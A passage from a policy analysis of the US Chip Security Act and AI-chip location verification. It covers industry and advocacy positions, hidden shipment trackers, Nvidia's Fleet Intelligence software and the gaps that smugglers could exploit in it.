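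Flynn also objects to "workload verification methods", which would check what kind of task a chip is running. The version of the bill he was discussing raised them as a possible later requirement. He fears, reasonably, that customers would take this as a demand to report their work to the US government. However, the seven associations that signed the 2025 letter faulted the bill for missing Chinese companies that use chips remotely, and checking workloads is one of the few technical methods that might help to find them. ITI and the signatories are separate bodies and need not agree, but together they tell legislators that the bill does too little about remote use and that it should not contemplate a tool for detecting it.

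Like the signatories, Flynn wants more staff and money for BIS. He also wants Congress to act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's better model.

SEMI represents companies that supply chip factories with equipment and materials. Its American policy priorities for 2026 include trade, workforce training, tax incentives and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip manufacturing. If SEMI has taken a position on the Chip Security Act, it is not easy to find. Its members mostly sell to factories rather than data centres, so the bill would affect them only indirectly.

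### AMD and Intel

AMD belongs to SIA, and NBC News names it alongside Nvidia when reporting the association's opposition. That doesn't establish AMD's own position, because associations often settle on one that their members can tolerate. No statement from AMD or Intel for or against the bill is easy to find.

AMD wrote about diversion in its own name in an August 2026 quarterly report to investors. It sells through several layers of distributors, resellers and server makers, and warns that some products reach an unauthorised "gray market", where they are more likely to end up with prohibited users. Its safeguards are customer screening, audits of distributors, export licences, and cooperation with police and non-governmental organisations, but it admits that these may not eliminate the risk. The passages on the grey market and export controls mention neither the Chip Security Act nor location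 verification.

The same passage may illustrate Flynn's "commercial reasons", although AMD does not make that connection. Grey-market products can lead to false warranty claims and damage the brand. They also make demand hard to forecast, because the company cannot see how much stock exists, and they compete with AMD's own sales at heavy discounts. A company that knew where its chips were could reduce some of these losses.

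AMD also describes a legal danger that the trade associations left out. In 2026 China's State Council issued two decrees, numbers 834 and 835, that give the authorities more power to punish foreign companies for carrying out or assisting other countries' export controls. AMD warns that it could face conflicting legal obligations. It does not apply this warning to location checks, but a company that reported missing chips to BIS might well be doing the kind of thing the decrees are meant to punish. A US mandate would not remove that danger, because Chinese authorities would be less likely than US officials to accept the mandate as an excuse.

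AMD's interests may also differ from Nvidia's. If the bill becomes law, Nvidia will already have its own software running at many foreign sites. AMD might have to catch up or rely on audits if Commerce wrote its rule around what that software can do, but it would have more freedom under a general standard. AMD would therefore have a reason to care about the details of the rule, though this doesn't show whether it wants a rule at all.

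### Why server makers' interests differ

Dell, Supermicro, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Gigabyte buy GPUs and build them into servers. It is hard to find any statement on the bill that Dell, Supermicro, HPE or Lenovo has made in its own name. They may have given their views to Congress privately or left the matter to their trade associations.

Server makers occupy a different position in the supply chain from Nvidia. A server maker chooses its resellers, so investigators are likely to contact it early when one of its machines turns up in China. It may also export the machine itself and need the licence. Huizenga's August 2025 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required licence holders to do the reporting. A server maker could then have been legally responsible for reporting on chips it could not locate on its own.

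Server makers control some of the software. They install firmware for the motherboard and the management controller, a small separate computer that lets an operator run the server remotely. A ping to verify a chip's location would still depend on Nvidia's GPU firmware, but the server maker might have to distribute the updates and deal with customers whose chips failed the check.

A location check could warn a server maker early that a reseller was dishonest, and a record of prompt reports would be useful evidence of the company's good faith. But the check could also count against the company, because US export rules treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. A server maker that saw one reseller's machines repeatedly stop responding, and kept supplying that reseller, would find it much harder to say it had been deceived.

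Supermicro has had to make that defence repeatedly in 2026. When American prosecutors charged three people associated with the company in March, *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* said that Supermicro was not a defendant and appeared to be a victim of their schemes. According to the National Law Review, the company did not dispute that the alleged conduct might have happened, and blamed individuals who had got round its controls. An investigation by its independent directors later found no evidence that any current senior manager had known about the alleged conduct, DIGITIMES reported in August.

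In a separate Taiwanese case, Supermicro said it had sold the servers to an authorised reseller after vetting that went beyond what governments required. It attributed the problem to later sales through several parties "beyond direct manufacturer control". Liang similarly told customers in Supermicro's *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that distribution through many layers was a challenge for the whole industry.

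Nvidia has put the responsibility closer to the server maker, while Supermicro has pointed to companies further down the chain. Huang publicly told Supermicro to tighten its export compliance after the Taiwanese detentions, according to Simply Wall St's *Nvidia Pressure Puts Super Micro Export Compliance And Growth Story In Focus*, and Supermicro announced that it would upgrade its compliance programme. The investigations were also reportedly pushing Nvidia to check AI servers more strictly (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

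A manufacturer may know where it sent a server but not where the server ended up. On 30 November 2026, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). A working location check might have shown that the server had left Malaysia, provided that someone had connected the server and nobody had fooled the check.

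Supermicro has called for better "supply chain visibility". Either location checks or better records from resellers could provide that, so the phrase is too vague to count as support for the bill.

### The trackers hidden in server shipments

Some servers have already carried location trackers without their buyers' knowledge. In August 2025, three weeks after the associations' letter, Reuters reported that US authorities had placed trackers in certain shipments of advanced chips. Fortune (2025) stressed that they did so only with selected shipments under investigation. American investigators have used such trackers for decades to follow other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

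*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Nation Thailand, cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server trade who said they knew of trackers in shipments from companies such as Dell and Supermicro. The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. BIS is typically involved, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may take part. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities do this, and its sources did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route.

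Dell said it was "not aware of a US Government initiative to place trackers in its product shipments". Supermicro said that it does not disclose its security practices and declined to comment on any action by the authorities. Nvidia said that it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, which does not rule out that someone else did. AMD did not reply. None of these replies is a position on the Chip Security Act, which would openly require location verification for chips in general rather than secret tracking of selected shipments.

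A hidden tracker and a ping also have different weaknesses. The tracker can report from a lorry or a warehouse while the server is switched off, and it does not need the buyer's network. But a tracker in the packaging shows only where the packaging is. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that smugglers have learned to search shipments from Dell and Supermicro for trackers and have sometimes removed them. A ping would still work if the packaging were thrown away, but only while the chip was running and connected.

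The hidden trackers complicate the associations' preference for enforcement over new technical requirements. They are part of ordinary enforcement, and a better-funded BIS might well use more of them. A foreign customer worried about American surveillance could reasonably prefer a published check to a device concealed in its server.

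## The case for a mandate, including from companies that sell tracking

A company that sells a server usually keeps its profit even if the buyer later sends the server to China, and most of the harm is to American security. The seller therefore has only a weak reason to look for missing chips, which is the main economic argument for making location checks compulsory.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act imply this argument more often than they state it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy think tank, comes closest to stating it in *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025), where it asks whether companies such as Nvidia oppose better enforcement because they are "afraid of what we'll find".

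### Where voluntary checks would be weakest

If checks were optional, sellers would tend to check the customers who least need it. A seller loses nothing by checking a customer it trusts, but checking one it doubts could lose it an order or reveal something that would oblige it to stop supplying that customer.

Cotton and Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsors, cited the Super Micro indictment in a March 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), says the smugglers allegedly used hair dryers to remove labels from real servers, then stuck them on dummy servers to fool auditors. The accused included a co-founder of the company, so some of the people with most to gain from defeating its checks allegedly worked there. A dummy with no working chip inside could not have answered a ping. But the bill would still let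 Commerce accept audits, the kind of check the dummies were allegedly meant to fool.

Sellers do bear some of the harm. They risk fines and prosecution, and AMD has told investors that grey-market chips undercut its sales. When demand for chips exceeds supply, a chipmaker also loses little by turning away a suspicious buyer, because another customer will buy the chips. The incentive argument therefore applies better to a small reseller that depends on one large customer than to Nvidia.

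The Foundation for American Innovation also supports another way to change these incentives, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report export violations 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. An employee could then profit from exposing a sale that the employer would rather not examine. This could work even if smugglers had fooled the location check, though it would work less well against a foreign shell company that never pays its fine.

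### One rule for every seller

A mandate could also protect careful companies from less careful competitors. Suppose two resellers in Singapore offer the same server, but only one insists on knowing where it goes. A smuggler will buy from the other, and so may an honest customer who dislikes the extra work. If the law required both resellers to check, neither could win business by skipping the check.

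This argument is most persuasive for server makers, resellers and neoclouds, which have many competitors. Nvidia has few rivals, and it can impose the same condition on its customers without a law, as it has begun to do with foreign neoclouds. But Nvidia's condition does not bind companies that buy from AMD, and Nvidia could drop it at any time.

Huizenga's June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives lets Commerce require more of some companies than of others, so the bill would not treat competitors entirely equally. That would be a sensible way to focus on risky buyers, but a Malaysian cloud company that had to answer pings could reasonably complain if an American competitor only had to submit attestations.

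Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would not have to add location verification to their chips. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft would have let Commerce respond with a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The June 2026 text does not name that power, but it requires Commerce to assess each year how competitive foreign chips are. Commerce could waive the mandate only if, among other things, its existing export powers had failed to deal with a large enough volume of foreign chips without location verification. American exporters could therefore lose sales for some time before getting relief.

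### The six companies' letter

On 18 June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. The OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) calls them "technology-tracking firms". The phrase "US industry" in its headline is misleading, because the signatories sell ways to track sensitive goods and the companies that sell the chips opposed the bill.

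In the letter, the six companies argued that the bill would close gaps in export controls and make American chip companies more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), which summarises an NBC News report. They said stronger verification would give chipmakers and their customers more confidence that they were obeying the law, and that this confidence could lead to higher sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions, access to more markets and broader chip agreements.

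The chip lobby expects the same requirements to hold the industry back. The two sides disagree about what limits sales abroad. The tracking companies assume that the obstacle is fear of diversion, both in Washington and among sellers, and that a good check would reduce it. The Semiconductor Industry Association and its allies worry more that foreign buyers might distrust a product that the US government requires someone to monitor. Both could be right about different countries. A check might help where Washington hesitates to approve large orders, but it would do little for sales where American companies can already sell freely.

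The signatories could gain business from a mandate. GeoComply, one of the six, sells location checks to companies in heavily regulated industries, and its technology runs on more than 200 million devices. In a February 2026 paper, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, a non-profit group that promotes American technology, urged Congress to pass the bill and predicted that location verification would probably become the main way to comply with it.

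That prediction matters commercially because a seller of electronic checks would gain much less if Commerce mostly accepted audits and company attestations. It would also gain less if Nvidia's own software became the standard. The paper says that "trusted entities" should control the landmark servers that send the pings, but the bill does not specify who would run them, so the contract to run them may be worth competing for.

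GeoComply's financial interest is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them, since chipmakers also have money at stake. Its explanation of how ping times limit how far away a chip can be is easy to verify because it depends on the speed of light. Its forecasts about chip sales deserve less weight because selling location checks gives it no special knowledge of what Malaysian data centres will buy.

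The paper's best example comes from a December 2025 report in *The Information*, a technology news site. According to the report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Nvidia chips that smugglers had first installed in data centres outside China. Companies that develop server equipment inspected the sites and cleared them. The smugglers then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. If the report is accurate, a single inspection would not have caught the smuggling, but regular pings should have shown that the chips had stopped responding.

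The paper also offers a precedent from finance. The Treasury Department's sanctions office expects online financial companies to know where their users are, and recommends that they use location data. American authorities have fined institutions billions of dollars for serving people in sanctioned places. The comparison shows that location checks can be a normal part of national security rules. But it also suggests an alternative to the bill, because the Treasury punishes companies for serving sanctioned users and only recommends the use of location data. Commerce could likewise increase the penalties for diversion and let each seller decide how to prevent it. The practical difficulty is that a smuggler can keep a chip disconnected, while a bank's customer has to go online to move money.

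The paper's argument about Nvidia's H200 chip is weaker. In January 2026 the US government began to allow sales of the H200 to some licensed buyers in China, but not to the military or state-owned companies. GeoComply and the American Security Fund cite the remaining limits as a reason for location checks, but a ping could not enforce them because a permitted buyer and a forbidden one might be in the same Chinese city. Their point about Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which were barred from China altogether, is better because any sign that one was there would be evidence of a violation.

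### How the advocacy groups differ

The Foundation for American Innovation presents the bill mainly as a way to sell more American technology. It wants the "aggressive diffusion" of American AI products worldwide, and considers location checks essential for doing this without helping adversaries. It concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It still expects software to deter large smuggling operations, because they would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

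The foundation hopes a firmware update could also locate Nvidia chips already abroad, though the current bill would not require this until the chips were moved or resold.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives more attention to what China does with the chips. Its paper *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites military research and the surveillance of Uyghurs. It then describes a dilemma for BIS, which can either restrict exports broadly, hindering smugglers but pushing honest customers towards Chinese products, or approve more exports and accept that many chips will be diverted. Location checks are meant to let the bureau approve more exports without more chips being diverted.

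Two of the group's claims are in some tension. It says that every chip sold to an adversary leaves one fewer for American companies, which is true only if supply is limited. But then a chip sold legally to Indonesia also leaves one fewer for them. Better checks would send the same number of chips to safer buyers, which would be good for security but would not raise sales much until factories could make more chips.

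FDD Action says almost nothing about new markets. It argues that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling unless companies have the technology to report possible diversion and are required to do so. The proposed law would probably not have caught one of its examples, the TSMC chips that turned up inside a Huawei processor, because the bill exempts contract manufacturers and Huawei was unlikely to have installed an American location check in its own product.

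These groups support the same bill for different reasons, which could matter once Commerce started writing the rule. A group that mainly wants to stop smuggling could accept strict checks with no easing of export controls, but the Foundation for American Innovation would have more reason to be disappointed. It still joined two other conservative groups, American Compass and Heritage Action, in asking House leaders to keep the bill in the annual defence package. American Compass's summary of their letter justifies the bill by its effect on smuggling and does not mention new markets.

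### Anthropic breaks with its trade group

ITI, the trade group for which Flynn wrote, asked the Senate and House Armed Services committees to strip the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills from the defence package. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, supports all three bills and decided to leave ITI over the dispute, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

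Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it competes with Chinese developers, which would have fewer chips if the bill worked. But it needs large numbers of chips, so it could pay part of any cost that sellers pass on. Its decision shows that ITI does not speak for the whole technology industry.

Public statements on the bill from any of the largest cloud companies are hard to find. The U.S.-based ones may have less reason to object than foreign neoclouds, because they might be able to rely on company attestation.

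### Whether checks would bring easier licences

The claim that checks would open markets is plausible, but it depends on Commerce approving more exports when smuggling falls. Suppose Commerce is willing to lose 500 chips a year to smugglers from one country. If one chip in 20 is smuggled, it can approve exports of 10,000. If checks cut the losses to one chip in 100, it can approve 50,000 and still lose only 500. But Commerce could also keep approving 10,000 and lose only 100.

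The bill does not commit Commerce to loosening export controls. Its original text says that security mechanisms may allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries, but only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force.

The July 2025 draft came closer to offering a reward. It would have required Commerce to develop incentives for companies to adopt enhanced mechanisms, "potentially" including faster processing of their licence applications. The June 2026 amendment still calls for incentives but no longer mentions faster licences. Commerce would have to tell Congress about any recommendations it had for relaxing controls on chips with security mechanisms, but it would not have to make any.

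The sponsors' public statements do not promise exporters easier licences in return for verification. When Cotton introduced the bill, he said it would let the United States "continue to expand access to U.S. technology", according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025). In a 2026 letter, he and Huizenga conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but said new methods would "open new markets". They asked Lutnick to start requiring technical measures against diversion, but did not ask for easier licences in return. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's statements after its vote are about security and jobs, and do not promise exporters anything either. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan tells officials to explore location verification, but it makes no such promise.

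The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate of the March committee text, says the bill would increase the number of export licences that the government denies, but does not explain why or give a number. This is evidence against the supporters' claim but does not disprove it, because approvals could also rise if more companies applied. The office does not forecast such a rise, however, and it notes that applicants for these licences have no presumption of approval.

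According to ProPakistani, supporters of a mandate say American companies could sell chips in Malaysia and Indonesia with less risk that the chips would later go to China. That would be a benefit if the checks work, but it is not a promise of new licences, and it would not by itself increase the number of chips that Washington lets a company ship.

### A certain cost for an uncertain benefit

Industry objects because companies would have to pay for the checks as soon as the rule took effect, while any easing of export controls would depend on later decisions by Commerce. CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects the rule to require new compliance procedures, audits and incident response plans, as well as coordination between companies' lawyers, engineers and sales staff, "without offering clear commercial upside". TechNet also warns that some countries might restrict American products in response.

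Supporters can reply that doing nothing is also risky for exporters. If smuggling continues, Washington may restrict sales to whole countries, and a company that can show where its chips are will have a better argument for an exception. But a mandate would not guarantee continued sales, because Commerce could require the checks and tighten its licensing anyway.

CSIS proposes voluntary verification, with easier access to American chips for customers that take part. Smugglers would be unlikely to volunteer, but Commerce could then examine the remaining buyers more closely. The customers who most need checking would still have unverified chips. Congress could instead keep the mandate and direct Commerce to process licences faster for sellers whose checks prove reliable. The July 2025 draft suggested a limited version of this, and restoring it would give chipmakers more reason to believe that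 verification will help them export.

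## Nvidia's own location software, from optional to required

Nvidia already makes software that can report where its chips are. In December 2025 the company presented the software as an optional maintenance tool. Less than a year later, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software.

### How the option became a requirement

Reuters reported on 10 December 2025 that Nvidia had privately shown customers an unreleased feature that could estimate which country a chip was running in. TechInformed reported that installation would be optional. The feature would rely on confidential computing, protections in newer GPUs that keep data secret and let a chip prove its identity. Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest, would get it first while the company looked into supporting older generations, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising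 smuggling concerns* (2025).

An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware about a service for monitoring the "health and inventory" of a customer's GPUs, but did not confirm that it could locate them. In a blog post that week, Nvidia called it "an opt-in, customer-installed service" and promoted it as a way to detect overheating and failing parts. The post repeated that Nvidia's GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors, and did not mention smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described the service as a possible deterrent to smugglers, but one that customers had to opt into.

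Nvidia released the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, for free in May 2026. Two neoclouds, Lambda and IREN, had tried it early and given feedback. Nvidia still promoted it mainly for maintenance, but customers could now also use it to check that their chips were genuine and that nobody had tampered with the firmware.

In early November 2026, Nvidia first made registration with Fleet Intelligence a condition for computing providers in South-East Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Providers that didn't need partner status could still refuse to register.

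On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the tool for all "non-US Neocloud providers", so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The company gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). Nvidia also did not define a neocloud or explain what would happen to one that refused.

### What the software sends to Nvidia

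Fleet Intelligence consists of a small program on each server, called an agent, and an online service that Nvidia runs. The timings below are the defaults given in *Configuration*, a page of Nvidia's technical documentation for the product.

1. The customer installs the agent and enrols the server, using a code from Nvidia.
2. Every minute, the agent sends Nvidia's service data on the server's health, such as temperatures, power use and errors. Every hour, it updates an inventory of the hardware.
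3. Once a day, the agent asks each GPU for measurements of its firmware. The GPU signs them with a key that Nvidia can recognise. The exchange includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values it expects for that firmware, and passes or fails the chip.
5. The customer sees the results on an online dashboard and can download them as a report.

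The third and fourth steps are attestation in the technical sense, and they work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The agent also runs on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but Nvidia does not offer attestation for them in this product. The record of a Hopper chip therefore relies on the server's own software, which a dishonest owner could alter.

Each entry in the inventory report can include a city, a country, a latitude and longitude, and the machine's internet addresses and serial numbers, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*. The customer also types in a label for the site, which Nvidia's *Inventory* calls a "compute zone". An auditor should give that label little weight, since the customer can type anything.

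Nvidia's documentation does not explain how the service works out the coordinates. Reuters reported in 2025 that the software would time communications between a customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, which is the principle behind ping-based verification. The Decoder says the accuracy should be similar to that of other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool that neoclouds must now use also relies on reply times.

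How reliable the coordinates are depends heavily on the method. The agent lets a customer send its traffic through a proxy, a computer that relays messages. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this, but if Nvidia only looked up the internet address a message came from, a proxy in Malaysia could make a server in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. A proxy could not shorten the reply time in the same way.

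Fleet Intelligence already has most of what a secure ping needs, including the fresh random number and the signed answer. But the attestation results that Nvidia lists don't include distance or location. A pass shows that a chip is genuine and runs the expected firmware, whether the chip is in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia could resolve much of the doubt about its location checks by publishing how it combines the reply time with the chip's signature.

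### Who sees the results, and what a customer can switch off

All this data goes to servers that Nvidia hosts. The service keeps it for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. A cloud provider can also receive alerts about machines it has rented to its own customers.

BIS does not appear to have its own account. Nvidia's *Reports* describes a signed inventory report that a customer can download and give to an auditor or regulator. The auditor can use Nvidia's public key to confirm that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since.

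The signature does not prove that the list is complete. Before downloading a report, the customer chooses a time range and can limit the report to certain sites or groups of machines. A neocloud could therefore hand over a genuine report that leaves out the site with missing servers, and a server it never enrolled would not appear in any report. To notice these omissions, the auditor would need a separate list of serial numbers for the hardware the neocloud had bought. Nvidia and the server makers could probably supply one, but Nvidia did not mention this in its announcement.

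Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software is read-only and cannot disable a chip or change how a GPU is set up. Outsiders can check part of this claim because Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's source code, but they cannot inspect the service the agent connects to in the same way. Installing the agent requires administrator rights, so a malicious update could do more damage than the current code allows.

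According to Nvidia's *Usage*, a customer can unenrol a server with one command, which deletes the server's credentials and stops the agent from sending anything until somebody enrols it again. The chips keep working after the server is unenrolled. A customer can also stay enrolled but switch off attestation, or run the agent offline and save its data to a file. Offline mode might suit an isolated data centre, but a file the customer made without Nvidia's service is much weaker evidence for an auditor.

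Leaving the service does create a trace. The dashboard shows which machines have gone offline, and according to *Fleet Intelligence*, Nvidia's release notes for the product, machines the service has removed still appear in inventory reports. An honest operator could use this to discover a theft, but a smuggler who operates the machines would be the one receiving the warning.

In a case like the DeepSeek smuggling that *The Information* reported, Nvidia would have a record on its own servers of when the chips stopped responding. It has not said whether its staff look for such patterns or would report one to BIS.

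### Optional, contractual and statutory checks

Nvidia has not published the terms of its new requirement. It will presumably write them into its contracts or make them a condition of future sales, since a company cannot fine its customers under export law. The table compares the new requirement with the optional product and with Huizenga's June 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act.

| | Optional software | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act |
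|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any customer that installs it | Neoclouds outside the US | Companies that Commerce names, whichever firm designed the chip |
| Who checks | The customer, using Nvidia's service | The customer, using Nvidia's service; Nvidia also visits sites | The companies bound by the rule; Commerce may also check |
| Who is told | The customer | The customer, and BIS if it audits | BIS, if the final rule requires reports |
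| What follows a breach | Nothing | Not announced; Nvidia could refuse further sales | Penalties under the Export Control Reform Act |

Refusing further sales could be a severe penalty, perhaps worse than a fine, for a neocloud that needs each new generation of Nvidia's chips to grow. The threat would also work quickly, because Nvidia would not have to prove anything in court. It would have much less effect on a shell company set up to make one purchase and then disappear.

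Nvidia would also be enforcing the rule against its own customers, and like any seller, it would have little incentive to do so. It has more reason to be strict while Congress is watching, as in the days before Huang's testimony, than it may have in two years.

The biggest practical difference is whether BIS learns that a chip is missing. The June draft lets Commerce require companies to report chips they cannot account for, but Nvidia has announced no such duty for neoclouds or for itself. Without one, BIS would find out only if it audited the right site and asked for the right report, or if somebody volunteered the information. BIS has few staff, so automatic reports would help it more than the ability to request them.

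A contractual rule has some advantages. Nvidia could start within weeks, while the Act allows Commerce a year to issue its rule. Nvidia could also correct a mistake without a government rulemaking, for example by giving providers with unreliable connections more time.

### The share of chips it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company does not publish a running total of those it has sold, but at a conference in Washington in October 2025, Huang said it had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs over that generation's lifetime and shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs so far. He counts each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because the package holds two large pieces of silicon. A customer would count about 3 million Blackwell chips, and about 7 million chips across the two generations.

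100,000 ÷ 7,000,000 = 1.4 per cent

The true share is probably lower, because Nvidia has sold another year's worth of chips since then. Huang expected sales of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, to reach 20 million by the end of 2026, or 10 million on the customer's count. Adding Hopper would raise the total to 14 million and lower the share to 0.7 per cent. Fleet Intelligence probably covers about one chip in a hundred.

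That total includes chips in the United States, which neither Nvidia's requirement nor the Act is meant to cover. If only a quarter of the 14 million were abroad, and every chip on Fleet Intelligence were among them, the software would still cover less than 3 per cent of the chips abroad. Some of the enrolled chips are almost certainly in the United States, since Lambda is an American company.

The 100,000 figure mostly reflects voluntary enrollment about six months after the product's full release. The requirement should raise it, perhaps by a lot. Nvidia's own cloud business runs "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, so the company has experience monitoring a larger fleet than its customers have enrolled so far.

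### Customers who remain outside

The requirement applies only to neoclouds. It doesn't cover foreign universities, banks or government ministries that run their own servers, or manufacturers with a few racks of GPUs in their factories. It also excludes large American cloud companies with data centres abroad, although they are unlikely to smuggle chips.

"Non-US" is also ambiguous. IREN, which helped test Fleet Intelligence, began as an Australian company and has data centres in Texas and British Columbia. Nvidia could classify IREN by its nationality or classify each site separately. Classifying by site would catch diversion better, because a chip's risk depends more on where it is than on where its owner is registered.

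Resellers are a more serious gap. A server in a reseller's warehouse has no agent on it, and if the reseller sends it to Shenzhen, it may never get one. Many neoclouds buy from server makers rather than from Nvidia. The requirement will apply to them only if Nvidia persuades companies such as Dell and Supermicro to pass it on, or refuses to support customers that have not enrolled.

Nvidia has not said whether neoclouds must enrol the chips they already own. It could require this before accepting a new order, which would bring in most providers that are still growing. A company that wants no more chips would have no reason to agree, and Nvidia may not know who owns a second-hand server.

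A buyer that hides its identity can avoid the rule by pretending to be some other kind of business, or by admitting to being a neocloud, promising to use Fleet Intelligence and then never enrolling the servers. Nvidia could catch the second trick without the buyer's cooperation by comparing the serial numbers of chips sold to neoclouds with those that appear on its service. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery, and it could start with large orders that have not appeared after, say, three months.

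Neoclouds are still a sensible place to start. They buy many chips, some are new companies with short track records, and they can rent computing power to Chinese firms as well as lose chips to them. But smugglers will notice which customers Nvidia checks, and some will probably switch to customers it doesn't check.

### How well this fits Nvidia's 2025 argument

In August 2025, David Reber distinguished optional software that the user controls, which he considered acceptable, from controls that someone else imposes on the user. The first version of Fleet Intelligence was the acceptable kind, because customers chose whether to install it, could read the agent's code and could remove it at any time.

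The new requirement drops the first of these conditions for foreign neoclouds. They have little choice but to accept the software while Nvidia is the leading supplier. Nvidia might answer that they agree to it when they place an order and can buy from AMD if they object. The same argument would justify a law requiring location verification, because nobody is forced to buy an American chip.

User control over the software is a harder problem. A dishonest neocloud that can switch off attestation or omit parts of a report can conceal missing chips. But if Nvidia forbids neoclouds from doing either, they no longer have meaningful control over the software. The requirement will therefore be less useful against smugglers the more closely it follows Reber's distinction.

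Nvidia seems to have kept Reber's objection to remote disabling but dropped his emphasis on choice. That position is defensible, but it gives Nvidia little reason to oppose the June draft of the Chip Security Act, which does not call for a kill switch. To oppose the bill, the company would have to argue that the government should not be the one to impose the location check, or that some customers need exceptions that Commerce might not grant.

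### Partners' reactions

Public comments from the foreign neoclouds that will have to comply are hard to find. The most useful reaction comes from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and opened a hub in Malaysia in 2026. Martin (2026) interviewed him on the day of the announcement for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

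Rudometkin's complaint was mostly about BIS rather than Nvidia. The bureau's November rules on remote access also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. He called the rules "another hurdle", said they added a layer of compliance for honest Malaysian customers who had already passed his company's checks, and worried about "vilifying an entire region".

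He was much more positive about Fleet Intelligence, provided his customers benefited. If promising to use the software would help them get approval for their GPUs, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". This supports the argument that companies will accept location checks in exchange for easier exports. But neither Nvidia nor BIS has offered that exchange. Rudometkin's company also has an American head office and sells servers, so a Malaysian neocloud might feel differently about sending its data to Nvidia.

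Lambda's chief scientific officer, Chuan Li, praised Fleet Intelligence when Nvidia released it, mainly because it gave early warning of failing hardware. Lambda had chosen to use it, and the new requirement does not apply to American companies. Still, Li's comment suggests that the software has some value to honest operators apart from export control, which should make the requirement easier to accept.

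### What Nvidia now supports in Congress

In the November announcement, Nvidia said it supports "efforts by Congress" to give the new remote-access rules a basis in statute, but it did not name a bill. The rules need a stronger legal basis because Congress wrote the export control laws mainly for goods, software and technology that cross a border. A cloud provider could argue in court that renting out a chip in Malaysia is not an export.

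The company also said it trusted Congress and the administration to limit which chips, and how many, could be sold to "countries of concern". In *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Bloomberg's reporters saw the whole package as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

Nvidia did not mention the Chip Security Act. It said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration against smuggling, without committing to any specific measure. Nvidia does not appear to have publicly endorsed the Act or said that it has dropped its earlier opposition to a mandate. It probably still opposes the Act, or at least does not support it, while voluntarily doing part of what the Act might require.

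A remote-access law may burden Nvidia less than a location mandate. The law's main duties would fall on cloud companies, which know who their customers are, while a location mandate could make Nvidia responsible for chips it sold years ago. A remote-access law would also bind cloud companies that use AMD's chips, so Nvidia's customers would not be at a disadvantage.

The same reasoning should make a location mandate more attractive to Nvidia than before. Foreign neoclouds that buy from Nvidia will soon have to run Fleet Intelligence, while those that buy from AMD will not, and the Act could impose checks on both. Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as a way of complying, especially if Nvidia closed the gaps in the software's reports. But Nvidia would lose the freedom to decide which customers to check and when to make an exception.

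## How much smuggling there is and whether ordinary enforcement can stop it

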